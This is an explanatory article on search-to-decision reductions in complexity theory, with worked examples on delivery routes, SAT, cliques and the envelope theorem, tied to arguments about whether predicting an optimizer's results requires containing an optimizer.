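# Search-to-decision reductions and predicting what an optimizer can achieve

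## What can be asked about an optimizer's result

A search-to-decision reduction is a fast procedure that constructs a solution to a problem using only the answers to yes/no questions about whether solutions exist. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computing time they take. It bears on how much a predictor has to compute to report some small fact about what an optimizer will achieve. An optimizer is any process that searches through many possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. Route-planning software, chess players, and the procedures that train neural networks are all optimizers. A coarse predictor reports only a few bits about the result, such as a yes or a rounded number.

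### Three questions about a delivery route

Suppose a van leaves a depot, visits customers A, B and C in some order, and returns. The depot lies 10 km from A, 12 km from B and 17 km from C. A and B are 6 km apart, A and C 8 km, B and C 9 km. Ignoring the direction of travel, the van has three possible rounds:

| Round | Length |
| --- | --- |
| depot – A – C – B – depot | 39 km |
| depot – A – B – C – depot | 42 km |
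| depot – B – A – C – depot | 43 km |

A decision question is a yes/no question about whether a solution with a stated property exists. An example is "Is there a round of at most 40 km?", and the answer here is yes. The answer to a value question is a number that measures how good the best solution is, here 39 km. The answer to a search question is a solution itself, here the list of stops in order.

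It is easy to list all the rounds for three customers, but for twenty there are about 1.2 × 10^18. Specifying one of those takes about 60 bits, while the answer to the decision question is a single bit however many customers there are.

The search answer gives the other two with little extra work. Adding up the legs of the shortest round gives the best value, and comparing that value with a given limit answers any question of the form "at most so many kilometres?" Going the other way looks much harder, since a "yes" alone leaves 10^18 rounds to choose from.

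### Checking a solution and finding one

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for a problem with n objects, the running time grows no faster than n^k for some constant k (*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI). Doubling n multiplies n^2 by four but squares 2^n, so trying all 2^n possibilities soon becomes impractical.

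The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Such a checkable solution is called a witness. The 39 km round is a witness for the claim that a round of at most 40 km exists, because checking it means adding four numbers. For large maps, nobody knows a general way to give a comparably short proof that no shorter round exists. So although a "yes" answer to a decision question in NP has a witness, a "no" answer may have no short proof.

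Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying all the groups. This problem, the delivery problem (known as the travelling salesman problem) and tens of thousands of others are reducible to one another, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

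A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The question of whether a round of at most 40 km exists is NP-complete when the map can be any size. The matching value question is NP-hard but not in NP, simply because NP is defined to contain only yes/no questions.

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A satisfying assignment is a witness. The corresponding value question is how many clauses one assignment can satisfy at most.

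An oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers one kind of question in a single step. Theorists use oracles to work out what would follow from having certain answers, without having to explain how to get them.

### The state of P versus NP

Whether P equals NP was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, when both Quanta Magazine and Computational Complexity reported on it. Researchers generally believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow agrees and does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine.

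A proof of NP-hardness shows that a problem has no polynomial-time method unless P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) explains that theorists rely on such assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. If P turned out to equal NP, the decision, value and search questions about delivery rounds would all have polynomial-time methods, and the hardness results would no longer be evidence that these questions are hard. The search-to-decision reductions would still be valid, because they turn answers into a solution regardless of how hard the answers are to get.

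Two assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP were refuted in October 2026. One was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which the 2016 post had listed among those that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. The other was the plain exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI found an algorithm that beats this bound, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that this changes little for other problems in NP; for example, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^n steps. The result doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than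 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any input that a computer could store.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), theorists have regarded this result as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself is still unproved.

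NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a fast method that is right on every instance, but it doesn't show that the instances a delivery company meets are hard. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, and treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

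### The argument that prediction needs an optimizer

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers language models trained to predict the next piece of text on the internet. He argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. For example, each entry in a list might give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever compiles the list picks two primes and multiplies them, but a predictor reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to know what comes next. This is a search question, and the correct continuation is a witness that can be checked with one multiplication.

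People are harder to predict than lists of primes in one respect, because much of what they write takes hours of deliberate effort. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* notes that GPT-4 has to predict such text in roughly 200 serial steps. The essay also compares the predictor to an actress playing a particular person. She has to work out which mistakes that person would make, but doing so does not make her equally prone to them.

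Readers of the essay disputed how much follows from this. One reviewer accepted that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly, but replied that this describes the task and leaves open what the trained system is. Another exchange was about the gap between the best score an objective allows and the score a limited system reaches. Yudkowsky's own example includes this gap, since he grants that GPT will not factor products of large primes, and a predictor can do badly on such hard entries.

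The concern about what a good predictor might contain comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Hubinger and colleagues point out that a training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches through possible parameter settings, but the network it produces usually is not. An image classifier, for example, has low error without searching for anything. But training could produce a network that runs an optimization algorithm of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure the base optimizer, and they warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

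Together, these ideas motivate much of the interest in coarse predictors. A competent agent chooses its actions by searching for ones that work. A predictor that has to name those actions can simulate the agent, including its search, or it can search for good actions itself and assume that the agent will find the same ones. Either way, the predictor contains an optimizer. If that is right, rewarding a system for accurate predictions about capable agents also rewards it for becoming the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

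The argument is most plausible when the output is a full plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, using the example of an AI that takes no actions and only prints a plan for curing cancer. Wentworth argues that the difficulty, and therefore the danger, lies in finding a good plan among exponentially many, so it matters little whether the AI then acts. A commenter objected that the same reasoning, applied to a plan for beating a chess grandmaster, would make chess programs dangerous, and asked how curing cancer is different. Others answered that chess programs do search, but in a small space cut off from the rest of the world. Both sides were discussing systems that output the plan, whereas a coarse predictor would output only whether a working plan exists, or how well the best one would do.

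### Expecting the win without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky also wrote the best-known description of a prediction to which the argument does not seem to apply, in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot foresee the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If asked to guess the next move, he could only look for the best move with a weaker player's understanding, so he would guess the same move for Kasparov as for "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is the stronger player, he assigns more probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won.

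The essay's other example is a friend driving the author to the airport through a city the author doesn't know. The author cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the trip ends, even without knowing where it begins. This prediction relies on rather abstract knowledge about the driver: the friend wants the author to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

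These predictions about optimizers are easy to make, and we already know that their targets can be reached. Cars get to airports every day, and Kasparov beats lesser grandmasters. We don't know this in the delivery problem. To predict whether an excellent route planner will find a round under 400 km on a twenty-stop map, we need to know whether the map has such a round. Trust in the planner is a reason to predict that its result will be close to the best possible, but how good the best possible result is remains a value question.

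### An optimizer treated as an oracle

Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, brings the two literatures together by treating an optimizer as a black box. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagines a device called Opt. Its input is a program U that assigns a real number to every string of n bits, and its output is a string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmax over x of U(x).

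Running Opt takes only n times as much computation as evaluating U once. Trying every string would take 2^n evaluations, so for n = 60 Opt uses as much computation as 60 evaluations instead of about 10^18. Christiano offers this as a loose model of machine learning, especially when the strings encode programs, and asks whether one could use Opt to build an AI that is both safe and as capable as an unsafe design. The unsafe design calls Opt twice, once to find a program that predicts the data and once to find a policy that earns high reward when interacting with that program.

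In the comments on the post, Christiano agreed that Opt corresponds to NP. Another commenter explained that the box can therefore search for an input on which a given policy behaves badly, but can't search directly for a policy whose worst case is good. To score each candidate policy, the program given to the box would itself have to call the box.

Opt answers search questions by returning a string that maximizes U. Evaluating U once on that string gives the maximum score, so Opt also answers value questions. A coarse counterpart would return only the maximum score, without the string that attains it.

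### How many answers, and about which result

The decision question for any single map is mathematically trivial, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Hardness is a property of families of questions that a single method must answer correctly. It can therefore apply to a device that anyone can question about any project and any variation on it, but not to a forecaster who says once whether a particular project will succeed.

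Changing the problem slightly and asking again can reveal part of the solution. In the delivery example, suppose we close the road between A and C and ask again whether a round of at most 40 km exists. If the answer changes to "no", every round that short must use the closed road, so we have learned one leg of the route from a device that only gives yes-or-no answers. Search-to-decision reductions ask a series of such questions until the whole solution is known.

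We can also distinguish between questions about the best possible result and questions about the result a particular optimizer attains. Suppose the van's driver always heads for the nearest customer not yet visited. That rule leads from the depot to A, then to B, then to C and home, a round of 42 km. The answer to "Is there a round of at most 40 km?" is yes, but the answer to "Will this driver finish within 40 km?" is no. Anyone can answer the second question by running the rule. That takes 190 comparisons of distances for twenty customers and about half a million for a thousand, which a computer can do quickly. But if an optimizer computes for a month, answering the question this way may take a month. For Opt the two questions have the same answer, because Opt always attains the maximum. The chess example is about what a given player attains. We can't infer from Kasparov's expected win over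 Mr. G whether perfect play wins from the opening position.

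## Proofs that answers about existence and value are enough to build a solution

In the delivery example, closing one road revealed one leg of the shortest round. Asking such questions about existence or value in the right order determines every part of a solution, and a proof shows how many questions this takes. Satisfiability is the simplest case.

### Building a satisfying assignment from yes/no answers

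SAT is the same problem as 3-SAT except that clauses can have any length. With 1 for true and 0 for false, consider this formula F:

(x1 or x2)(not x1 or x3)(not x1 or not x3)(not x2 or x3)

Suppose we have an oracle that answers whether a given formula is satisfiable. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, uses it to find a satisfying assignment for any formula with variables x1, …, xn:

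1. Ask whether the formula is satisfiable. If the answer is no, stop, because there is nothing to find.
2. Put x1 = 0 into the formula and ask whether the simplified formula is satisfiable. If the answer is yes, keep x1 = 0. If it is no, put x1 = 1 instead, without asking again.
3. Do the same for x2 in the formula that step 2 left, then for x3, and so on up to xn.

When x1 = 0, the clauses that contain "not x1" are true and drop out, while "x1 or x2" shrinks to "x2". On F the procedure runs like this:

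| Question: is the formula satisfiable … | What is left of F | Answer | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as it stands? | all four clauses | yes | continue |
| with x1 = 0? | (x2)(not x2 or x3) | yes | x1 = 0 |
| with x1 = 0, x2 = 0? | false | no | x2 = 1 |
| with x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0? | false | no | x3 = 1 |

Four answers yield x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, and this assignment makes all four clauses true. (Formulas with only two variables per clause are easy to solve without an oracle. The procedure is the same for formulas that are not.)

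To prove that the procedure always works, we show by induction that the current formula is satisfiable after every step. It is satisfiable after the first question, because otherwise the procedure would have stopped. Now suppose the formula is satisfiable just before we set xi. If the oracle answers yes for xi = 0, we set xi = 0, and the simplified formula is satisfiable. If the oracle answers no, every satisfying assignment has xi = 1, so setting xi = 1 leaves a satisfiable formula. Once xn is set, no variables remain, and a satisfiable formula without variables is true. The chosen values therefore satisfy the original formula. The procedure asks one question at the start and one per variable, for a total of n + 1.

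Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) starts from a formula that has a satisfying assignment, so it needs only n questions. We could also skip the last question, because by then the formula has no variables left and we can evaluate it directly. Hadzilacos bounds the work between questions by roughly the square of the formula's length. Even without these savings, 1,001 answers replace a search through 2^1000 assignments for a formula with 1,000 variables.

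The procedure depends on the fact that a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable with x1 = 0 or with x1 = 1. Each case is another SAT question about a smaller formula. Theorists call a problem self-reducible if its instances can be solved in this way, although many lecture notes, including those by Katz and Hadzilacos, use the word for any problem that has a search-to-decision reduction. The questions are adaptive, meaning each depends on earlier answers, and the proof assumes that every answer is correct.

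Because the procedure always tries 0 first, it finds the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order. Trying 1 first would find the last. A search question requires only some satisfying assignment. Jenner and Torán, in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*, discuss a theorem by Watanabe and Toda about a device that returns some satisfying assignment, with no control over which one. Unless every "no" answer in NP also has a short proof, there is no general way to get the last satisfying assignment in dictionary order from a single use of such a device.

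### Asking how a witness begins

Fixing part of a solution to a SAT problem leaves another SAT problem, but the same may not be true of other problems. If we fix the first three stops of a delivery round, the remaining question is how to complete a partial round, which is no longer just whether a map has a round of at most 40 km. Katz proves that every NP-complete problem still has a search-to-decision reduction.

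Take any NP-complete problem and write its witnesses as strings of bits. Then define a second problem: given an instance x and a string b, does x have a witness that begins with b? This problem is also in NP, because a witness that begins with b proves a "yes" and a computer can check it quickly. By the definition of NP-completeness, some fast procedure f translates every question in NP into a question of the original kind with the same answer. So an oracle for the original problem can also answer questions about how witnesses begin:

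1. Ask, through the translation f, whether x has a witness that begins with 0. If not, and x has a witness at all, it begins with 1.
2. Append 0 to the bits found so far and ask again. If the answer is no, change the 0 to 1.
3. Continue until the witness is complete.

This takes one question per bit of the witness. For the map with twenty customers, we can write each stop as a five-bit number, so a round is a string of 100 bits. We can then find a round within the limit, if there is one, with an opening question and 100 more.

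The translation turns the question "Is there a round of at most 400 km whose list of stops begins 01101?" into a question about whether some other map has a round within some other limit. That map can be much larger than the first and may not resemble any map a delivery company would use. The oracle has to be right about these artificial maps too, so the proof does not cover a predictor that is accurate only on ordinary ones.

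NP-completeness is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. Katz's example is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Theorists don't believe it is NP-complete, but it has a direct search-to-decision reduction. We attach the same distinctive tag to one node in each network and ask whether the tagged networks still match. If they do, some correct matching pairs those two nodes, so we keep the tags and move on to the next node. If they don't, we try another node in the second network. For networks of n nodes, this takes at most about n²/2 questions.

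Jenner and Torán write that a yes/no algorithm can be used to find a solution "in all natural cases". Factoring whole numbers is a likely exception, since a computer can quickly tell whether a number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (Bodirsky and Guzmán-Pro, 2025) proves a more general limit on self-reducibility, which is that NP contains problems that are not equivalent to any problem with the either/or structure of SAT. The proof assumes that for some problems, a computer can check solutions within 2^(cn) steps for some constant c, but finding them takes more than 2^(cn) steps for every constant c.

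### Deleting vertices until a clique is left

An optimization problem has a best value as well as solutions, and we can use the value to test which parts of a solution are necessary. A clique is a set of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, such as the group of Facebook users who are all friends. *Search and Optimization Problems*, a set of course notes from 2015, gives a reduction that finds a largest clique. (*Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) states it for yes/no questions, but it is easier to follow with value questions.)

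We first ask for the size k of the largest clique. Then we delete the nodes one at a time, in any order, and ask for the largest size again after each deletion. If the answer has dropped below k, we put the node back before moving to the next one.

Suppose five people are linked by the friendships A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. The largest clique has three members. If we delete A, the answer is still three because B, C and D form a clique, so we leave A out. Deleting B, C or D now lowers the answer to two, so we put each of them back. Deleting E changes nothing, so we leave E out. We have found the clique {B, C, D} with six value questions. If we instead start with E and work backwards, we delete E and D and end up with {A, B, C}, which is just as large.

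The procedure always leaves a clique of size k in the network, because we undo any deletion that destroys the last one. Each node we put back belongs to every clique of size k in the network at that moment, and later deletions cannot create new cliques. So at the end, every remaining node belongs to every remaining clique of size k, which means the remaining nodes are exactly one such clique.

If the oracle answers only yes or no, we can find k by asking about sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. We then ask after each deletion whether a clique of size k is left. For n nodes, this takes at most 2n questions.

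### Raising distances until a route is left

Finding the best value from yes/no answers takes more care for the travelling salesman problem. A clique can't be larger than the number of nodes, but even a short input can contain a thirty-digit distance, and counting up to it would take far too long. Hadzilacos therefore uses binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each question. If every round in the delivery example is shorter than 64 km, we first ask whether there is a round of at most 31 km (no), then ask the same about 47 (yes), 39 (yes), 35 (no), 37 (no) and 38 (no). These six answers show that the best value is 39 km. With distances in metres, binary search takes 16 questions, whereas trying 1 m, 2 m, 3 m and so on takes 39,000.

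Hadzilacos leaves finding the route as an exercise. One solution is to test the roads one at a time. We raise a road's length to 100 km, which is longer than the whole best round of 39 km, and ask for the new best value. If it is still 39 km, some best round avoids the road, so we leave the length at 100 km. Otherwise we restore the old length.

| Road raised to 100 km | Best round now | What we do |
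| --- | --- | --- |
| depot – A | 43 km | restore |
| depot – B | 42 km | restore |
| depot – C | 39 km | leave at 100 |
| A – B | 39 km | leave at 100 |
| A – C | 131 km | restore |
| B – C | 130 km | restore |

The four restored roads are depot–A, A–C, C–B and B–depot, which form the shortest round. The proof is the same as for cliques, with "raise" in place of "delete". Every restored road belongs to every best round that is still available, and no best round can use a road of 100 km.

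This takes one value question for the original map and one per road. If 210 roads connect twenty customers and a depot, we can find a shortest round among the 1.2 × 10^18 possible ones with 211 value questions. Once we know that the best value is 39 km, a yes/no question is enough for each road. We ask whether there is still a round of at most 39 km.

### The solution as a gradient

If exactly one round is the shortest, adding 1 km to a single road is enough to show whether that round uses it, so we don't need to raise the length to 100 km. Adding 1 km to depot–A, depot–B, A–C or B–C on the original map raises the best value from 39 to 40 km, while adding it to depot–C or A–B leaves the best value at 39. In the order of the table, the changes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where a 1 marks a road in the shortest round.

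This is an instance of the envelope theorem, which economists use to work out how the best attainable value responds to a change in conditions. Let S be a finite set of possible solutions, each written as a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xn). Let c = (c1, …, cn) be the weights of the objective, and define

V(c) = max over x in S of c·x, where c·x = c1x1 + … + cnxn.

Suppose that x* is the only best solution for the weights c. Every other solution then scores lower by at least some fixed amount d > 0. If we change the weights so slightly that no difference between two solutions' scores moves by as much as d, x* is still the best. For all weights c' near c we therefore have

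V(c') = c'·x*.

Near c, then, V is a linear function, and its slope in the direction of each weight ci is xi*. In other words, the gradient of V at c is the best solution x*. Anyone who can ask for V at c and at n slightly changed sets of weights can compute the whole solution by subtraction. (For a shortest round the maximum becomes a minimum, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

Economics has a version known as Hotelling's lemma. If we know the maximum profit a firm could make at every set of prices, we can work out how much of each good it would produce, because that quantity is the rate at which maximum profit rises with the good's price.

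This works only when the best round is unique. If the road from the depot to C were 14 km long, two rounds would tie at 39 km. An extra kilometre on depot–A or B–C would then raise the best value, because both rounds use these roads. An extra kilometre on any other road would make no difference, because at least one of the two rounds does not use it. We would learn the two shared roads but not a complete round. V has a kink at this point and therefore no gradient. The procedure in the table above still works, because it leaves lengthened roads at their new length and so eliminates one of the tied rounds.

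We can also break ties in advance by making every round's length slightly different. We add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 km to the lengths of the six roads, in the order of the table. The additions total less than 1 km, so when the original distances are whole numbers, a round that was longer than another stays longer. The best value is now 39.796875 km. In binary, the part after the point is 110011, which is again the list of roads in the shortest round, so a single answer to a value question gives the complete solution. Jenner and Torán describe a similar encoding for cliques, in which one number contains both the size of a clique and its members, and larger cliques always get larger numbers.

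The precision of a predicted value therefore matters a great deal. An exact value for a specially prepared instance can contain as many bits as the solution. A predictor that rounds to the nearest kilometre would output 40 km here, which gives no information about the route.

In the 1980s, Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved a broader theorem about convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The theorem covers several questions about such a set, including whether a given point belongs to it, how large a linear objective can get on it, and which point makes the objective that large. If we know a large ball around the set and a small ball inside it, a polynomial-time method for one of these questions gives polynomial-time methods for the others, up to an error that we can make as small as we like. The theorem is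 also useful for combinatorial problems, because a linear objective reaches the same maximum on a finite collection of solutions as on the smallest convex set that contains them.

### How running time carries over

Suppose a decision method for SAT takes at most T(n) steps on formulas with n variables, and T never decreases as n grows. The search procedure calls this method n + 1 times, each time on a formula with at most n variables, so it takes at most (n + 1)T(n) steps plus a small amount of work between calls.

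Even this estimate is too high for slow decision methods, because each question is about a formula with one fewer variable than the last. If T(n) = 2^n, answering all the questions takes 2^n + 2^(n−1) + … + 1 steps, which is less than twice the time for the first question. Finding a satisfying assignment then takes at most about twice as long as learning that one exists.

The same inequality limits how much faster a predictor can be if it reports only a yes or a no. If every search method needs at least R(n) steps on some satisfiable formula with n variables, then every correct decision method needs about R(n)/(n + 1) steps on some formula with at most n variables. With 1,000 variables, the predictor could be faster by a factor of at most about a thousand, which is tiny next to 2^1000. This limit applies only to predictors that are right about every formula, but it holds however they work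 inside. The theorem shows that a short program that calls the predictor n + 1 times is a search method. It doesn't establish the conclusion of the argument about simulated agents, that the predictor itself contains a search for solutions.

For other NP-complete problems, the saving depends on the translation in the prefix argument. If the translation turns an instance of size n into one of size n², a decision method that takes 2^n steps gives a search method that takes about 2^(n²), which may be slower than trying every possible solution. A polynomial-time decision method still gives a polynomial-time search method, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. But for the slow methods known today, direct reductions such as those for SAT, cliques and delivery rounds are much more useful than the general theorem.

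### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the running time of the best decision methods for 3-SAT did change, at least for extremely large formulas. The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers formulas with n variables, m clauses and at most k variables per clause, for any fixed k. Its running time, as Computational Complexity gives it, is

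(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". Since log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, whereas the hypothesis required it to stay at or above cn for some c.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a bound of the same form. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic has formalized the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages.

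Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes Anthropic's method, which turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of the strings on its links. Counting the satisfying assignments means multiplying the matching table entries for every possible choice of strings and adding up the products. Doing this directly takes about 2^S steps for S shared bits. The algorithm rewrites the sum so that it can merge groups of nodes with little computation, then repeats the process on the smaller network. Each further level squares the number of nodes K and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, which is 1/√2 in the construction that Majdoddin uses throughout. Because squaring K doubles log K, the exponent per bit falls in proportion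 to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the bound.

The search procedure for SAT works unchanged with this algorithm. Giving a variable a value never makes a clause longer, so every question is still about a formula with at most three variables per clause. Multiplying the running time by n + 1 leaves a bound of the same form, so finding a satisfying assignment also takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0, once n is large enough.

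Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. We can use these counts to choose a satisfying assignment at random, with each equally likely. If a formula has 10 satisfying assignments and 7 of them have x1 = 0, we set x1 = 0 with probability 7/10 and x1 = 1 otherwise, simplify the formula, and continue with x2.

Majdoddin shows that Anthropic's method also answers the value question for 3-SAT. With whole numbers in the tables, the method counts the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, in 2^O(m/√(log m)) steps, where m is the number of clauses. The largest j with a count above zero is the greatest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. To find such an assignment, we can fix the variables one at a time and keep each choice that leaves this number unchanged. In terms of the number of variables, this improves the running time only when the formula has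 few clauses per variable.

### Problems and sizes that the faster algorithms do not reach

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if we can translate that problem into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), we can do this for problems such as Independent Set, the problem of finding a large set of nodes with no links between them. The same is true of finding a large clique, because a clique becomes an independent set if we swap the linked and unlinked pairs. Together with the deletion procedure, this gives an algorithm that finds a largest clique among n nodes in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0, again for large enough n.

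The new bound can be less useful when a condition concerns the solution as a whole, such as a requirement that the chosen nodes form a connected network. A formula can express this naturally by assigning each node a neighbour that leads towards a common root. Identifying one of n nodes takes log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound gives an exponent of roughly n √(log n) log log n. This is larger than n, so the method is slower than trying all 2^n sets of nodes.

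The travelling salesman problem runs into the same difficulty. Listing n stops in order takes about n log n bits, even before the formula adds up any distances. The best algorithms already take only about 2^n steps. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A witness needs only n bits, one for each number, but the formula also has to carry out the addition. If the numbers have about n bits each, the standard way of doing this needs on the order of n² extra variables. The best algorithms for Subset Sum take about 2^(n/2) steps, and Computational Complexity confirms that OpenAI's algorithm does not improve on this. Speeding up all of NP in this way would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01.

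The new algorithms don't come close to that, because their exponent is smaller than n but eventually larger than n^0.99, or any other power of n below the first. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) therefore propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that many hardness results that used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could find the shortest delivery round between n points on a flat plane in 2^o(√n) steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps.

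The bound shows why the new algorithms are no help in practice. Even with a hidden constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √(log n) is 1 for a formula with 2^16 (about 65,000) variables. It falls to 3/4 at 2^64 variables and to 1/2 at 2^256 (about 10^77). The real constants are much worse. The version of OpenAI's algorithm in an appendix to its paper is exhaustive search below Szeider's figure of 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

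Exhaustive search is also a weak standard, since much better algorithms for 3-SAT already exist. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's original algorithm would overtake the best of them at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and improves this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). The crossover is lower for counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with only one clause per variable. Majdoddin reduces it from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin calculates that the crossover cannot fall below about 2^6000 variables for any algorithm that merges nodes in the same grid-like way, whatever its constants.

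## Proofs about how many answers are needed and how many errors they may contain

The reduction for SAT uses about one yes/no answer per variable. A procedure that uses far fewer answers can't gain much from them, because a computer can try every combination of answers the oracle might have given.

### Trying every possible answer

Suppose a polynomial-time procedure finds a witness using k yes/no answers from an oracle. We can do without the oracle by running the procedure once for each of the 2^k possible sequences of answers and stopping any run that exceeds the time limit. One of these sequences is correct, so at least one run produces a witness. We find it by checking every candidate. For an optimization problem, we check which candidates are valid solutions and keep the one with the best value.

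This takes about 2^k times as long as the original procedure. If k is at most c log n (with logarithms to base 2, here and below), then 2^k is at most n^c, so O(log n) bits of predictions speed up a procedure by at most a polynomial factor. One bit can reduce the running time by at most about half, and 20 bits can reduce it by a factor of at most about a million. This holds for any questions, adaptive or not, and for any predictor, however powerful. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can find satisfying assignments for all satisfiable formulas with only O(log n) bits of help on each.

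The argument works only for outputs that we can check. The largest clique among n people has one of only n possible sizes, so the candidates are easy to list, but nobody knows a fast way to tell which one is right. A few bits can therefore give the answer to a hard question about the optimal value. But knowing the size speeds up the search for the clique itself by a factor of at most about n, because we could instead run the search once for each possible size.

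### Reading a solution out of one number

The limit depends on the number of bits, so a single answer can carry a lot of information if it is a long number. In the delivery example, adding small fractions to the road lengths encodes a whole route in the decimals of a single answer, the route's length. The same method works with whole numbers.

Suppose three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, have weights 3, 5 and 3. The independent set with the highest total weight is nodes 1 and 3, worth 6, while node 2 alone is worth 5. If we multiply every weight by 8, then add 1 to the first, 2 to the second and 4 to the third, the new weights are 25, 42 and 28, and the best independent set is worth 25 + 28 = 53. Dividing 53 by 8 gives 6, the old best value, with remainder 5. In binary, 5 is 101, or 4 + 1, which are the amounts added to nodes 3 and 1, so those nodes form the best set.

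For n nodes with whole-number weights, we multiply each weight by 2^n and then add 2^(i−1) to the weight of node i. As with the roads, the additions are too small to reverse the order of any two sets, and they break all ties.

Rounding destroys this, because 53 to the nearest ten is 50 = 6 × 8 + 2, and the remainder now corresponds to node 2, the worse solution. Now suppose 100 nodes have weights such that the best value can be any number up to 2^110. About 7,700 steps of 1% lead from 1 to 2^110, so 13 bits are enough to give the value to within 1%. By the guessing argument, one such rounded value can speed up the search by a factor of at most about 7,700, whereas the exact value gives the solution without any search.

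### Krentel's classification

In 1988 Mark Krentel classified optimization problems by how many questions a polynomial-time procedure must ask an NP oracle to compute the best value. According to Chen and Toda's summary in *On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions*, the length of the shortest delivery round is among the hardest functions computable with polynomially many questions, and the size of the largest clique is among the hardest computable with only O(log n). The two classes are equal only if P = NP. So unless P = NP, the best value is strictly harder to compute for delivery rounds than for cliques, even though the decision versions of both problems are NP-complete. The upper limits come from binary search, which uses about one answer per bit of the value, and distances can have far more bits than clique sizes.

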